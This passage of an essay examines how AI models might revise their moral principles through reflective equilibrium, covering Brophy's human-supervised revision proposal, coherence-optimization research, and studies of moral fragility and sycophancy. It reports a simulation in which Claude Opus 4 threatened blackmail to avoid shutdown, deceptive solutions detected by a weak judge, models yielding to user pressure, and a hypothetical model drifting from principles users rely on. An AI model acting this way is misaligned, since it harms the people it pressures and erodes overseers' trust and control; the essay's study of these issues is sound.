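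The comparison also obscures the difference between a model that violates a good principle and one that follows a bad principle. In a simulation by Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 sometimes threatened to reveal an engineer's affair to avoid being shut down. Brophy describes this as a loss of equilibrium between the model's judgements and its principles. But the incident gave nobody a reason to doubt that blackmail is wrong, so the developers needed to fix the model and keep the principle. An assistant that kept quiet about Dana would have followed the absolute rule perfectly, and the rule would have been at fault. Training that treats every mismatch between judgement and principle as the model's mistake can't correct a bad principle.

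Anthropic's original constitutional training used written principles to correct the model's responses, with no step for revising the principles in light of those responses. When OpenAI used public judgements to revise its Model Spec, its staff decided which ones should change the document.

Brophy proposes making revision a regular part of the process. Software would check whether a model's judgements contradict its constitution, and persistent conflicts would trigger a review of the constitution under human supervision. Reviewers would test draft principles on scenarios with a diverse group of people and then against ethical theory, law and psychology. He hasn't built this system. A program that detects contradictions could find the conflict between Dana's case and the absolute rule, but the reviewers would still need an argument about what confidentiality is for to decide which of the two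 to give up.

### Training a model to be coherent

Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, take the human reviewers out of the process. They want to explain how a language model can become more accurate by reworking its own answers, without anyone telling it which are right. Their answer is that such methods search for answers that fit together. They define the *coherence* of a set of answers as the logarithm of the probability that a model assigns to the whole set:

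χ = log₂ P(a₁) + log₂ P(a₂ given a₁) + log₂ P(a₃ given a₁ and a₂) + …

In their example, 30% of people put mayonnaise on both burgers and chips. The rest put mustard or something else on burgers and ketchup or something else on chips, with 17.5% choosing each of the four combinations. Ketchup is more popular than mayonnaise on chips, by 35% to 30%. But the most coherent pair of answers is mayonnaise on both, which scores −1.74, against −2.51 for mustard on burgers and ketchup on chips.

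A real model has too many possible combinations to check, so the algorithm picks one question, has the model answer it again with its other current answers in view, and repeats. Qiu and colleagues show that a debate between two copies of a model is a version of this procedure, because each side rewrites its argument in response to the other's. They connect their work to reflective equilibrium, although their procedure has no separate set of principles. It is closer to a variant discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in which a person brings judgements at every level of generality into line with one another.

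The theory explains why coherence might help. The quantity −χ is roughly the number of bits needed to describe the answers, so coherent answers follow patterns that take little space to state. If a set of answers does well on N questions with known solutions, its accuracy on all the questions will probably be similar. The difference is at most

√((−2χ + log₂ e + log₂(1/δ)) / 2N)

with probability 1 − δ. With 1,000 known solutions and 95% confidence, the limit is about 15 percentage points for answers that take 20 bits to describe and about 32 points for answers that take 100.

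Qiu and colleagues also prove that a lower limit on accuracy is highest when the probabilities come from the model that best approximates the source of the data. They assume that, in practice, this is a language model trained on a vast amount of text. They note that the result concerns the worst cases and that they haven't compared their method with other ways of favouring simple answers.

In one experiment, the researchers gave a small model, Llama-3.2-1B, 100 school mathematics problems and ran 40 rounds of the procedure. Over 100 runs with the best setting, average accuracy rose from 24.9% to 35.6%. Accuracy on 200 separate problems rose from about 30% to 40%. Each run's best round averaged 45.9%, but identifying that round required the answer key. In early trials, the answers sometimes collapsed into a narrow pattern that was coherent but inaccurate, so the researchers tied half of the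 sampling to the model's starting point.

Another experiment used a tiny model to judge GPT-5's solutions to hard mathematics problems, some written honestly and others under instructions to be incorrect but convincing. When the tiny model judged solutions one at a time, it rated the deceptive ones as more probable. But honest solutions to related problems made each other easier to predict, and a score based on that effect favoured the honest ones. The result is striking for such a weak judge, but it may not extend to deception that nobody asked for.

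Qiu and colleagues also compared different sources for the probabilities. As the models got larger, coherence tracked the quality of other models' answers better when the probabilities came from a model trained only to predict text than when they came from a chat model trained with RLHF. They suggest that training on preferences weakens the link between coherence and accuracy. But they measured quality with ratings from LMArena, where people vote for the answer they prefer, so the experiment provides little evidence about truth.

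### Coherent and wrong

None of these experiments involved a moral question. For moral questions, the main worry about coherence is that a consistent set of views can still be wrong. The philosopher Richard Brandt raised this objection to reflective equilibrium, arguing that if nobody has shown that people's initial moral beliefs are credible, making them fit together might produce only a coherent fiction.

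Qiu and colleagues reply that the search for coherence starts from everything a model has learned from its training text, so most false but internally coherent views will conflict with some of it. They add that the moral defence of slavery broke down because it conflicted with the idea of universal human rights. The reply works well for arithmetic, where a wrong method usually conflicts with a lot of correct working, but it is much weaker for ethics. If a model were trained only on what Europeans published in 1700, accepting slavery might well make that text easier to predict. People can also resolve the conflict with universal rights by changing their view of rights instead of their view of slavery, as many slaveholders did when they denied that the rights applied to the people they enslaved.

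Defenders of the wide method have a better reply, which is that someone who has considered rival principles, the best arguments against their view and the relevant evidence is usually more credible than someone who hasn't, even if neither is certain to be right. A scientist who refuses to give up creationism can follow every laboratory procedure and still reach absurd conclusions, and we don't blame the procedures. Scanlon goes further and denies that a careful search for equilibrium is enough to show that a person's principles are justified. So if an assistant reports that its views on confidentiality are in equilibrium, its users should still ask which objections it considered.

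### Do language models change their minds for good reasons?

To help people revise their views, a model has to respond to good arguments, resist bad ones, and give the same verdict when only the wording changes. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen, 2026) tested the last of these requirements with 129,156 judgements by four models about everyday dilemmas. Superficial edits changed the verdict 7.5% of the time, about as often as the models' verdicts varied without any edits. Retelling the same events from a different point of view changed it 24.3% of the time. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may be more consistent.

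People have the same weakness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a study in which the order and framing of cases swayed professional philosophers despite their expertise. People who know this can compensate by considering a case in several versions. A developer could have an assistant do this routinely, for instance by retelling the company's request from an employee's point of view.

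Models can also be inconsistent when reasoning within a single moral theory. Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026), in *Incoherent by Design?*, asked models to reason as deontologists, utilitarians or virtue ethicists, converted the answers into logical statements, and looked for contradictions within each school. They conclude that the models fail to stay consistent with their earlier answers. This makes it harder to use a model as a partner in reflection, because a contradiction might reveal a real problem with a principle or might only reflect the model's own inconsistency.

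Pressure from users raises a different problem. *Moral Sycophancy in Vision Language Models* (2026) tested how models respond when a user contradicts their first judgement about an image. Accuracy fell for every model on one benchmark but often rose on another, where most models still scored below 50%. A model that starts out mostly wrong can improve just by changing its answer, so a rise in accuracy isn't evidence that it responded to a reason. *Right or Wrong, Models Comply* (2026) calls the problem "directional blindness", because models give way whether the user pushes them towards a better judgement or a worse one.

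Making a model more consistent may not by itself improve its moral judgement. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) examines models trained on moral arguments that they had scored themselves, and describes the result as "decisive but pliable". It tests consistency by checking whether a model's verdict survives when the options appear in reverse order. It tests what it calls validity by checking whether the model resists a user's slanted account of a quarrel, and whether it can identify the accepted moral of a fable. A model could do well on the consistency test and still side with whoever is telling the story.

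A more direct test would start with a model that endorses the absolute rule on confidentiality. Some users would give it Dana's case, and others would only insist that the rule is stupid. A model that revises for reasons should change the rule in response to Dana's case but not to mere insistence. It should also apply the change to other cases, for example by protecting a child whom a user plans to hurt, while still refusing the company that wants to read its staff's chats.

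### Different starting points, different results

People may still disagree after careful reflection. Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023), in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, simulated communities in which every member was guaranteed to reach an equilibrium. The communities still rarely settled on a small number of shared equilibria, even under many constraints on how members deliberated. In the confidentiality example, two developers with identical starting judgements could end up with different rules because one cares more about simplicity.

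Scanlon replies that two people can trace where they diverged. They can ask whether they began with different judgements, gave up different ones, or considered different principles, and whether either would now choose differently. If both are content with every step, he thinks their views may be equally justified. Tracing the steps would show the developers that they disagree about simplicity and not about whether Dana deserves protection, but it wouldn't give them a single rule. They could then look for terms that each accepts for different reasons, as contractualists do.

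A machine could help because tracing such disagreements is tedious. It could record each revision and the case that prompted it, and search for other cases where the two rules give different advice, such as a user who threatens only himself. The developer with the simpler rule may find that she can't accept its advice in such a case, or the other developer may find that he has added so many exceptions that nobody can predict them.

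### When the model moves ahead of its users

A model that revised its own principles could also abandon ones its users rely on. It might consider thousands of cases overnight and conclude that confidentiality should give way whenever disclosure would do more good than harm. Each step might look reasonable, but a user who had told it about her marriage would have done so under the old rule, and other users would not know what they could safely tell it. Giving faithfulness more weight would slow this drift, but it would also keep the model close to its initial judgements, which probably came from its developer.

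The model could propose changes and let people decide on them, which is roughly what Brophy recommends. This would preserve most of the benefit. The model could present a draft amendment with the case that prompted it, the other verdicts it would change and the best argument for leaving the rule alone. In the example, the company's staff could check that the exception for danger doesn't give the company access to their chats, and object if they thought it did.

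This arrangement is slow, so some users would be subject to a bad rule before anyone had approved a better one. Reviewers could also approve a bad amendment because the model argued for it well, and a model that gives way under pressure might draft whatever its reviewers seem to want. But keeping the principles fixed also has drawbacks, since the absolute rule would stop the assistant from saying anything to anyone before Friday.
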